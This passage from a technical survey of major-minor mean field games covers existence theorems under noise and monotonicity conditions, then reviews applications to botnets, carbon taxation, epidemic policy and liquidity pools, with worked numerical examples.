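Delarue and Mou use noise to handle long horizons. They prove that for any horizon $T$ there is a threshold $\sigma_0^*(T)$ such that, if $\sigma_0 \ge \sigma_0^*(T)$, the game has an equilibrium for every starting position and every starting crowd. This equilibrium is unique among those that depend only on the starting point and the major player's noise and in which the minor players' strategy is Lipschitz in the crowd. A small change in the starting crowd changes the minor players' strategy only slightly. With slightly smoother costs, the master equations have exactly one smooth solution. Delarue and Mou believe this is the first result of its kind for arbitrary horizons.

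The main tool in the proof is Girsanov's theorem, which lets us treat a steered random path as an unsteered one by changing the probabilities of the paths. If the major player steers at speed 1 for four units of time, the steering moves it by 4, while noise with $\sigma_0=20$ typically moves it by $20\sqrt4=40$. Because the steering is small relative to the noise, the probabilities need only a small correction. Two different strategies for the major player therefore lead to nearly the same distribution of paths, and the minor players face nearly the same game under either one. That game is close to a mean field game with common noise, where monotonicity arguments apply.

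The noise also appears in the master equations as the term $\tfrac{\sigma_0^2}2\partial^2_{x^0}$, which smooths the value functions in the major player's position but not in the crowd variable $\mu$. For $\mu$, the proof relies on the Lasry–Lions condition. Together, the noise and this condition bound the slopes of the value functions. Delarue and Mou then solve the game on a short last interval, use the resulting values as the final costs for the interval before it, and continue back to the start. The bound on the slopes keeps the intervals from shrinking as they go back.

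In the example, steering moves the major player by an amount proportional to $T$ and noise by an amount proportional to $\sqrt T$, so the ratio of steering to noise grows with time. This suggests why the threshold may rise with the horizon. To find a threshold that works for all horizons, Delarue and Mou assume that the running interaction between the two sides fades. The major player's running cost must approach a function $F^0(x^0)$ that does not depend on the crowd, and the minor players' running cost must approach a function $F(x,\mu)$ that does not depend on the major player. The differences, added up over the whole game, must stay below a constant independent of $T$, and so must the sensitivity of the major player's running cost to the crowd.

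An influence that decays like $e^{-t}$ meets this condition because its total over any horizon is less than 1. A constant influence fails it because its total grows in proportion to $T$. The final costs $g$ and $g^0$ can still link the two sides. The condition would suit a large firm whose entry temporarily disturbs a market, but not a regulator whose rules matter as much in the tenth year as in the first. For such a regulator, the theorem still gives an equilibrium over ten years, but it may require more noise than over one year.

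The noise condition also restricts which major players the model can describe. When distance is measured in units of the noise, the control cost of moving a given distance is multiplied by $\sigma_0^2$, so strong noise is equivalent to a high control cost. The condition may hold for a commodity producer whose output depends heavily on the weather, but it fails for a government that sets a tax rate exactly as it wishes.

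### Monotonicity for both sides together

*Lipschitz solutions to mean field games with a major player and applications*, also by Meynard, replaces additive costs and the Lasry–Lions condition with another assumption, joint displacement monotonicity. Ordinary displacement monotonicity compares two crowds person by person. Let $X$ be a random player's position in one crowd and $Y$ the same player's position in the other. The condition on a cost $f$ is

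$$\mathbb E\big[(\nabla_xf(X,\mu_X)-\nabla_xf(Y,\mu_Y))\cdot(X-Y)\big]\ge0.$$

Roughly, if some people in a crowd move, the change in the cost must push them back.

For the cost $\tfrac12(x-km)^2$, the left-hand side is $\mathbb E[(X-Y)^2]-k(\mathbb E[X-Y])^2$, which is non-negative for all pairs of crowds exactly when $k\le1$. The linear-quadratic equation has a solution over every horizon for exactly these values of $k$. The Lasry–Lions condition requires $k\le0$, so it excludes players who want to stay near the average.

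Other games satisfy the Lasry–Lions condition but not the displacement condition. Suppose each player's cost depends only on their own position, and there are two equally good positions with worse ones between them. The Lasry–Lions sum is then zero, but the displacement condition fails because the cost pushes two players on opposite sides of the middle apart. A displacement monotone cost that ignores the crowd has to be convex in the player's position, and this one is not.

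The joint version includes the major player's position. It requires a strictly positive push back against any combination of differences in the minor players' positions, the slopes of their value functions and the major player's position, with a suitable weight on the last. A linear example, also not from the paper, shows what this means. Let a minor player pay $\tfrac12(x-\theta x^0-km)^2+\tfrac12u^2$, and let the major player move according to

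$$dx^0=(-b\,x^0+e\,m+u^0)\,dt+\text{noise}.$$

Here $\theta$ is how strongly the crowd follows the major player, $e$ is how strongly the crowd drags the major player along, and $b$ is a force that returns the major player to zero. With $\theta$ and $e$ non-negative, a suitable weight exists exactly when $k<1$, $b>0$ and

$$\theta\,e<(1-k)\,b.$$

The product of the influences in the two directions must be smaller than the product of the two restoring forces. For example, if $\theta=1$, $k=\tfrac12$ and $e=0.2$, then $b$ must be above 0.4.

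In this example the crowd affects the major player's movement, which the additive model does not allow. But the condition fails if the force $b$ is zero, even when the two sides have no influence on each other. It therefore excludes the simplest case of Delarue and Mou's model, in which the major player moves only by steering, with control cost $\tfrac12(u^0)^2$. Meynard acknowledges that requiring the major player's drift to be monotone in its own position has strong implications. An interest rate that tends to return to a normal level would satisfy this requirement, but a firm's capital stock that changes only through investment would not.

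The theorem is otherwise similar to that of Delarue and Mou. For every horizon there is a noise level above which the game has exactly one Lipschitz solution, a pair of functions that give the major player's value and the slope of a minor player's value and need not be smooth. Meynard proves that such a pair gives a Nash equilibrium, the only one in which the minor players use a Lipschitz strategy. Over a short horizon, Lipschitz coefficients and any positive noise on the major player are enough for a unique solution, without monotonicity. The solution extends backwards from the final time as long as its slopes stay finite, and the monotonicity condition keeps them finite.

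The threshold is the same at all horizons, even if the interaction between the two sides does not fade, when the major player's effort cost does not depend on its position or the crowd, or depends on them only weakly. The additive-cost condition therefore reappears, but only for the major player. Otherwise, the major player must discount the future heavily. Meynard finds that case less interesting because such a major player hardly cares about a long horizon.

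### When players respond to what others do

In some games, players are affected by one another's actions as well as their states. For example, traders who sell at the same time push the price down for one another, however much each of them holds. In these games, called mean field games of controls, the mean field is the joint distribution of states and actions.

Interactions through the actions add a fixed-point problem at each time, because each player's best action depends on the distribution of everyone's best actions. Suppose the effort cost is $\tfrac12u^2+\rho\,u\,\bar u$, where $\bar u$ is the crowd's average action, and write $U$ for the slope of a player's value function. The best action satisfies $u+\rho\bar u=-U$. Averaging over players gives $\bar u=-\bar U/(1+\rho)$, so there is a unique solution unless $\rho=-1$. Displacement monotonicity in the actions requires $\rho>-1$. Neither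 separable rewards nor additive costs allow the product $u\,\bar u$ in the cost.

Meynard's results cover such games, and the paper is, to the author's knowledge, the first to formulate Nash equilibria for them with a major player. It excludes the case where the minor players react to the major player's current action while the major player's movement depends on theirs, because this would create another fixed point.

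For the commitment version, *An Extension of Major-Minor Mean Field Game Theory* (Muñoz González, 2026) extends the model of Bensoussan and colleagues to the joint distribution of states and actions. The major player's action also enters the minor players' dynamics and costs directly. The paper derives conditions that optimal strategies must satisfy but leaves open whether an equilibrium exists and is unique.

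Meynard also gives an extragradient method that converges geometrically under the joint monotonicity condition, so each round reduces the error by at least a fixed percentage. Each round solves systems whose forward and backward parts are decoupled. Cui and colleagues' theorem for fictitious play gives a much slower rate, one over the learning time.

A simple game shows how an extragradient step works. One player picks a number $x$ to minimise $xy$ and the other picks $y$ to maximise it, so the equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$. If both players repeatedly step in the direction that is best at their current point, they spiral away from the equilibrium. With a step size of 0.5, their distance from it grows by 12% each round. In the extragradient method, they take a trial step, find the best direction at the new point, and then move in that direction from where they started. With the same step size,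 the distance now shrinks by 10% each round. The trial step corrects for the other side's response, and such responses also make equilibria between a major player and a crowd hard to compute.

### How much noise is enough

| Result | Main restriction | Horizon | Noise on the major player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-quadratic models | Linear dynamics, quadratic costs | As long as the equations have a solution | Irrelevant, unless players are risk-sensitive |
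| Mou and colleagues | Smooth coefficients | Short | May vanish |
| Delarue and Mou | Additive costs, Lasry–Lions condition for the minor players | Any | Above a threshold |
| Meynard | Joint displacement monotonicity | Any | Above a threshold |

Delarue and Mou prove that their noise threshold exists but do not give its value. Someone with a calibrated model of a large bank and its competitors could therefore check the additive form and the Lasry–Lions condition, but not whether the noise is strong enough.

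Meynard's proof does contain a formula for the threshold, which depends on how steep the coefficients are, how strong the monotonicity is and how strongly the two sides react to the major player's control. For a horizon $T$, one of its terms has the factor $e^{(\gamma-2\lambda)T}$, where $\lambda$ is the major player's discount rate and $\gamma$ comes from the other constants. If $\gamma-2\lambda=1$, extending the game by ten units of time multiplies this term by about 22,000. The noise actually required may be far lower, since the formula only gives a level that is sufficient for the proof. In the linear example with the restoring force $b$, the threshold does not depend on the horizon if the major player's other costs are Lipschitz, but it still has to be worked out from the constants. Neither theorem comes with a numerical threshold for a particular game. One can compute the 0.80 for the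 ice-cream boat only because that game has a single step and two places to stand.

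## Uses: regulators, epidemics, computer security and markets

*Applications of Mean Field Games in Financial Engineering and Economic Theory* (Carmona, 2020) discusses bitcoin mining, energy markets, economic growth and contract design. Models that add a major player often concern regulators, attackers or large financial firms. Many of these models illustrate a theorem or test a numerical method. Few meet the separability conditions, because contagion and market prices let the crowd affect what happens to each player.

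### A hacker and a network of computers

A botnet is a network of computers that a hacker has infected and controls remotely. *Mean-field-game model for Botnet defense in Cyber-security* (2015), by Kolokoltsov and Bensoussan, treats computer owners' decisions about protection as a mean field game in which the hacker is not a player. Carmona (2016), in *Probabilistic Analysis of MFGs IV*, makes the hacker the major player.

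Each computer is either defended (D) or unprotected (U), and either infected (I) or susceptible (S), which gives four states. At any time the owner can leave the protection as it is or order a switch, which takes effect after a random delay. An unprotected, susceptible computer becomes infected at the rate

$$v\,q^U+\beta_{UU}\,\mu(UI)+\beta_{DU}\,\mu(DI).$$

Here $v$ is the strength of the hacker's attack and $q^U$ measures how easily the attack gets into an unprotected computer. The other two terms represent contagion from infected computers. The same formula applies to defended computers, with different constants, and infected computers recover at a constant rate. An owner pays $k_D$ per unit of time for protection and loses $k_I$ per unit of time while infected. The hacker has no state, chooses $v$, pays $k_Hv$ and earns an amount that depends on the distribution $\mu$. Carmona looks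 for a closed-loop Nash equilibrium but gives no numerical solution.

As a made-up example, suppose no computer has protection, direct attacks infect susceptible computers at rate 0.1, contagion adds 0.4 times the infected share, and infected computers recover at rate 0.3. In the long run half the computers are infected, compared with a quarter if there were no contagion. If the hacker stops attacking, contagion alone keeps a quarter of the network infected indefinitely. If every computer has protection that halves the rates of direct attack and contagion, a quarter are infected during the attack and the infection dies out afterwards.

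If infection costs 1 per unit of time and protection costs 0.16, the owners would not all buy this protection. When nobody else has it, an owner who buys it is infected a third of the time instead of half, which saves 0.167. But when everyone has it, an owner who drops it is infected 40% of the time instead of 25%, a loss of 0.15, which is less than the 0.16 saved. In equilibrium about half the owners buy protection and 37% of computers are infected. Each owner's total cost is then about 0.45, compared with 0.41 if everyone were protected.

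The rewards in this game are separable. The owners' costs contain no crowd term, so the minor players' monotonicity condition holds with zero on the left-hand side. The contagion terms make the transitions non-separable. If the malware spreads only by direct attack, for example through emails from the hacker, those terms are zero and the transitions are separable too.

Carmona and Wang developed their finite-state theory with this game in mind, and the theory allows contagion, but their existence theorem does not cover the game as Carmona wrote it. The theorem requires that the major player's control not affect the minor players' rates and costs, whereas the attack strength $v$ appears in every infection rate. It also requires each player's best action to be unique and to change gradually. Ordering a switch carries no penalty, so an owner either always orders it or never does, and jumps between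 the two when the values cross. The limit of many players requires a third assumption, that minor players stop leaving a state once its share of the population falls below some threshold, but in the botnet game the last few infected computers still recover at the usual rate.

Small changes to the game would fix these problems. The attack strength could be a state that the hacker adjusts over time, orders and adjustments could carry a small quadratic cost, and the rates could change when a state is almost empty. Even then, Carmona and Wang verify their last condition, a bound on how steep the value functions become, only for short horizons. For longer horizons, they prove that any smooth solution of the equations for the players' values gives an equilibrium, but not that one exists. A numerical attempt looks feasible, since the grid of Cui and colleagues has about 300,000 points with four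 computer states and shares rounded to multiples of 1/120.

Applying the model to a real network would also require estimates of its constants. *Neural Parameter Calibration for Finite-State Mean Field Games* (2026) uses the botnet game as a test case for inferring such constants, treating the attack strength $v$ as a fixed number rather than a player's choice. It does not infer $v$, because $v$ and the vulnerabilities $q$ appear only as a product. A strong attack on secure computers can therefore produce the same infections as a weak attack on vulnerable ones. This ambiguity matters more when the hacker is a player, since the hacker's cost depends on $v$ alone.

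### A regulator and carbon-emitting firms

Aksamit, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Switching to a Green and Sustainable Finance Setting*, model a regulator who taxes a continuum of identical firms. A firm's state consists of the logarithm $X$ of its share price and its total emissions so far, $\gamma$. It chooses an emission rate $u$. The regulator chooses a tax rate $u^0$ and has no state. The firm's state follows

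$$dX=\big(u-u^0-\tfrac12\sigma^2\big)\,dt+\sigma\,dW,\qquad d\gamma=u\,dt,$$

so emissions raise the share price and the tax lowers it. The firm wants a high final share price and pays a running cost of $\tfrac12u^2(u^0)^2$. The regulator pays $\tfrac12(u^0)^2$ for taxing and, at the end, the average total emissions minus the average $X$.

The equilibrium is open-loop in Carmona and Zhu's sense, meaning that the regulator takes the firms' emission plans as given. Aksamit and colleagues extend Carmona and Zhu's maximum principle to games in which a player's best action can depend on more quantities, such as the other side's action. They solve this example explicitly and find $u^0=-1$ and $u=1$. The tax $u^0$ is negative, so the regulator subsidizes polluters despite wanting to punish them.

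This happens because each unit of emissions adds one unit to $X$ and one to $\gamma$, and the two cancel in the regulator's final cost, so the regulator is indifferent to emissions. The remaining cost is $\tfrac12(u^0)^2+u^0$ per unit of time, which is smallest at $u^0=-1$.

Raising the weight on emissions does not help. If emissions counted double, the regulator's cost per unit of time would be $\tfrac12(u^0)^2+u^0+u$, apart from a constant. A regulator that takes $u$ as given would still choose $-1$, firms would still emit at rate 1, and the cost would be 0.5. A regulator that could commit would account for the firms' response, $u=1/(u^0)^2$, and choose $u^0\approx-1.54$, an even larger subsidy, which reduces emissions to 0.42 and the cost to 0.07. The firms' cost contains the square of the tax, so a subsidy deters emissions as much as a tax of the same size, and it also raises share prices.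 Aksamit and colleagues name a comparison with the commitment version as future work.

In their second example the regulator's running cost is $\tfrac12(u^0)^2/\bar\gamma$, where $\bar\gamma$ is the firms' average total emissions. They describe this as punishing high emitters more. In equilibrium, though, the subsidy equals $\bar\gamma$, so it grows as the firms pollute:

$$u^0=-(3t)^{1/3},\qquad u=(3t)^{-2/3}.$$

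At $t=9$ the subsidy is 3 and the emission rate is $\tfrac19$. At the start the emission rate is infinite, and the integral of its square diverges. The paper allows only strategies for which this integral is finite, so the solution is not admissible, although the firms' costs are finite. In a third example the regulator's cost also contains the tax multiplied by the average $X$. Aksamit and colleagues could not solve this example explicitly and expect that most richer versions cannot be solved explicitly either.

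In all of these examples, the transitions do not depend on the crowd and the firms do not affect one another. The firms' rewards become separable if the tax counts as a state of the regulator. The regulator's reward is separable only in the first example, where the crowd has no effect on anyone's decisions. The paper uses no data.

Aksamit and colleagues drew on an earlier model by Dayanıklı and Laurière, in which several populations of electricity producers each face their own tax regulator. The earlier model uses a version of Carmona and Zhu's Nash equilibrium with several major players, the regulators.

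### Governments that commit to a policy

Commitment is often the more natural assumption for an epidemic, because a government announces rules and people then adapt to them. *Optimal incentives to mitigate epidemics* (Aurell, Carmona and colleagues, 2020) uses the SIR model, in which people are susceptible, infected or removed (immune or dead). Each person chooses a contact level $u$ between 0 and 1. A susceptible person becomes infected at the rate $\beta\,u\,Z$, where $Z$ is the infected share of the population multiplied by the average contact level of the infected. The two contact levels multiply, so if everyone halves their contact level, the infection rate falls to a quarter.

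The government recommends a contact level for each health state and makes a final payment to each person. A person's cost includes a penalty proportional to the square of their deviation from the recommendation, and a further penalty for being infected. People can reject the scheme, so a policy is feasible only if a person's expected cost in the resulting equilibrium is no higher than a threshold. The government picks the feasible policy that gives it the best outcome, which depends on factors such as how many people are infected.

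Leaving the payment aside, one can work out how people respond. Infected and removed people follow the recommendation exactly, since their own contacts no longer affect their health. A susceptible person balances the penalty against the risk of infection and chooses

$$u=\ell-\frac{\beta\,Z\,\Delta}{c},$$

where $\ell$ is the recommended level, $c$ the weight of the penalty and $\Delta$ the expected cost of becoming infected now. With $\ell=0.9$, $\beta=0.3$, $Z=0.05$, $\Delta=10$ and $c=1$, the person chooses 0.75. People are therefore more cautious than the government asks when the disease is common or dangerous. Aurell and colleagues observe this in simulations of a larger model, which also has states for people who are incubating the disease and people who have died.

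The simulations also show that self-interested people take enough care to make the epidemic milder than it would be without any precautions, and that early action, such as a lockdown, has more effect than later action. The method for computing the government's policy rewrites the problem so that all its equations run forward in time. A finite population can then be simulated, with neural networks that represent the policy and the players' controls and are trained to reduce the government's cost.

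The infection rate contains the product of a person's own action and the actions of the infected, so the transitions depend on the crowd's actions as well as its states. The running cost has no crowd term and is separable if the recommendation is treated as the government's state. Aurell and colleagues stress that other costs would fit their framework. They chose this one partly because it makes the numerical method easier to evaluate.

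*Epidemic Control using Stackelberg Mean Field Game with Budget Constraint* (Liu and Dayanıklı, 2026) models a government that has a limited budget for distancing guidelines and vaccination and again anticipates the equilibrium among the people. The model leads to a forward-backward system of ordinary differential equations. Liu and Dayanıklı prove existence and uniqueness results and compute solutions with a fixed-point iteration.

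A budget can violate separability in a second way. If each vaccine dose costs money and people decide whether to accept it, the government's remaining budget, which is part of its state, depends on the crowd.

*Mean Field Stackelberg Game for Production and Carbon Emission Reduction* (2026) applies a commitment model to emissions policy. A leader chooses price adjustments and abatement measures, and many different regions respond under a cap. The model enforces the cap by reflection, which gives a process that reaches its limit the smallest push needed to keep it from crossing. An exact solution is out of reach, so the paper proves an approximate one. It first fixes the leader's strategy and finds an approximate Nash equilibrium among the $n$ regions, then optimises the leader's strategy against this response. The errors for the leader and the regions both go to zero as $n$ grows.

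### A liquidity provider and traders

A liquidity pool is an automated market for two currencies on a blockchain. In a constant-product pool, a trade must leave the product of the two reserves unchanged, apart from fees. If a pool holds 1,000 ETH (a cryptocurrency) and 2,000,000 USDT (a token that tracks the dollar), a trader who takes out 10 ETH must bring the USDT reserve to $2\times10^9/990$. The trader therefore pays about 20,200 USDT, 1% more than at the initial price of 2,000 USDT per ETH. In a pool twice as large, the trader would pay 0.5% more. Liquidity providers deposit both currencies in the pool and receive the trading fees.

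Muñoz González (2026), in *Complex Markets and Mean Field Games*, models one liquidity provider as the major player and the traders as minor players. A trader's state is their holdings of the two currencies, and their action is their trading rate. The provider chooses how fast to add liquidity to the pool or withdraw it. The traders' average trading moves the pool's price, and the provider's deposits determine by how much.

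Arbitrageurs also trade with the pool but are not strategic players. They buy or sell until the pool's price is within the fee of the price on an outside market, and they profit at the provider's expense. In a constant-product pool without fees, the rate of this loss is $\sigma^2/8$ times the value of the pool, where $\sigma$ is the volatility of the outside price. At a daily volatility of 4%, that is 0.02% a day, or about 7% a year, which the provider has to recover through fees.

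Muñoz González calls the article an open research proposal and presents no existence result or computations. The equilibrium notion is ambiguous. The article distinguishes its major-minor game from a classical Stackelberg game, but the provider optimises against the traders' equilibrium response, which amounts to commitment like a Stackelberg leader's. The provider's problem has the same form in the work of Bensoussan and colleagues, which the model follows.

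The equations also need correcting before they can be used for computation. Under the stated sign convention, the pool's reserves grow when the provider withdraws funds. The article treats the same expressions as profits to maximise in one part and as costs to minimise in another. The provider's running reward is its ETH holding multiplied by the trend in the price, with no term for fee income, although fees are the reason to provide liquidity. Arbitrage losses affect this reward only through their effect on the price.

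A trader's ETH holding changes through their own trading and random shocks, independently of the crowd, while their USDT holding depends on the crowd through the price. The trader's reward multiplies their own trade and holding by expressions that contain the crowd's trades and the provider's liquidity. Muñoz González lists this multiplicative coupling first among the obstacles to an existence proof, since it rules out the additive decomposition used for simpler pools. The article proposes calibrating the model with public blockchain transactions.

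### Contagion, shared stocks and prices

| Model | Major player chooses | Equilibrium | Transitions without the crowd? | Separable rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | Strength of attack | Closed-loop Nash | No: contagion | Yes |
| Taxed firms | Tax rate | Open-loop Nash | Yes | Only in the simplest example |
| Epidemic of Aurell and colleagues | Recommended contacts, final payment | Commitment | No: contagion | Yes, for the people |
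| Liquidity pool | Liquidity | Commitment, in effect | Only for ETH holdings | No |

Only the simplest tax example among these models has fully separable rewards and transitions, and in it the crowd influences nobody. In the others, the crowd has an influence through contagion or prices, which prevents full separability. Shared stocks, such as a reservoir or the caterer's food in the test game of Cui and colleagues, pose a similar problem.

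Modellers can defend simple equations by arguing that they isolate one mechanism and allow exact solutions. They can also argue that the crowd's influence could often be moved from the transitions into the rewards, but whether this works depends on the kind of influence.

The separability assumption fails for contagion. A model could charge susceptible people for each infected person they meet instead of infecting them, but then it would leave out the person-to-person spread that the government wants to control. In the botnet example, the infected share would be 25% instead of 50%, and the infection would die out once the attack ended. Leaving out contagion is acceptable when most infections come from outside. If the contagion coefficient is 0.02 instead of 0.4, the infected share is 26% with contagion and 25% without it. An island where most cases arrive with travellers might qualify, with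 the number of arrivals as common noise. An epidemic that spreads locally requires contagion in the transitions and an algorithm without a convergence guarantee, as in the epidemic game of Cui and colleagues.

The defence often works for shared stocks, as with the emissions total in the model of Aksamit and colleagues. Each firm's state includes its own emissions so far, and the total is an average over firms. The total is therefore part of the mean field and can enter the rewards freely. If it were a state of the regulator instead, the regulator's state would depend on the crowd. The same approach works for a reservoir if each household's state includes the water it has drawn. The level is then the inflow so far minus the households' total, and rewards can depend on it.

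This works until the reservoir is empty. Households then can't draw water, so their transitions depend on what others have used. A hard cap on emissions has the same effect once firms reach it. A fine at the end avoids the problem if it is proportional to each firm's own total emissions and rises with the total across all firms. The separable form allows such a fine because it multiplies a firm's state by a function of the crowd. The fine also satisfies the monotonicity condition because high emitters lose most when total emissions are high.

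Prices look worse, since a trader pays the price multiplied by the amount they buy, and the price depends on the crowd. But there is another way to keep the accounts. Suppose a trader holds 2 units at a price of 100 and buys 3 more while the crowd's purchases push the price to 103. If the trader pays the new price, their wealth changes by

$$5\times103-3\times103-2\times100=6,$$

which is the old holding of 2 multiplied by the price change of 3. The 3 units just bought drop out. If each trader's state includes their previous and current holdings, the reward contains only the state and the crowd, as separability requires. The trader's own surcharge depends on the trade and on the size of the pool. It fits the separable form too, if the size depends mainly on the provider's deposits.

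Monotonicity is harder to satisfy. Suppose the price rises by a fixed amount $\kappa$ for each unit of the average holding, and let $d_t$ be the difference between the average holdings of two crowds that start out equal. The Lasry–Lions terms, added up over the game, come to

$$\kappa\sum_t d_t\,(d_{t+1}-d_t)=\frac\kappa2\Big(d_T^2-\sum_t(d_{t+1}-d_t)^2\Big).$$

If all traders must sell everything by the end, $d_T=0$ and the total is at most zero. The condition can still fail at individual steps, but the convergence proof of Cui and colleagues uses only the total. If traders may keep their holdings and value them at the final price, the total can be positive, because each purchase raises the value of what everyone already holds. It can also be positive if a liquidity provider, acting as a major player, adds liquidity during the game, which changes $\kappa$. The device therefore suits traders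 who must close their positions in a pool of fixed depth.

These devices also enlarge the minor players' state. Including the previous holding turns ten possible holdings into 100 states, far too many for a grid over populations. One alternative that does not need separability is a linear-quadratic model, which some studies use for a large institutional investor among high-frequency traders. The price can then respond to the average trading rate, but it must be linear in the trades. In a constant-product pool, this is accurate only for trades that are small compared with the reserves.
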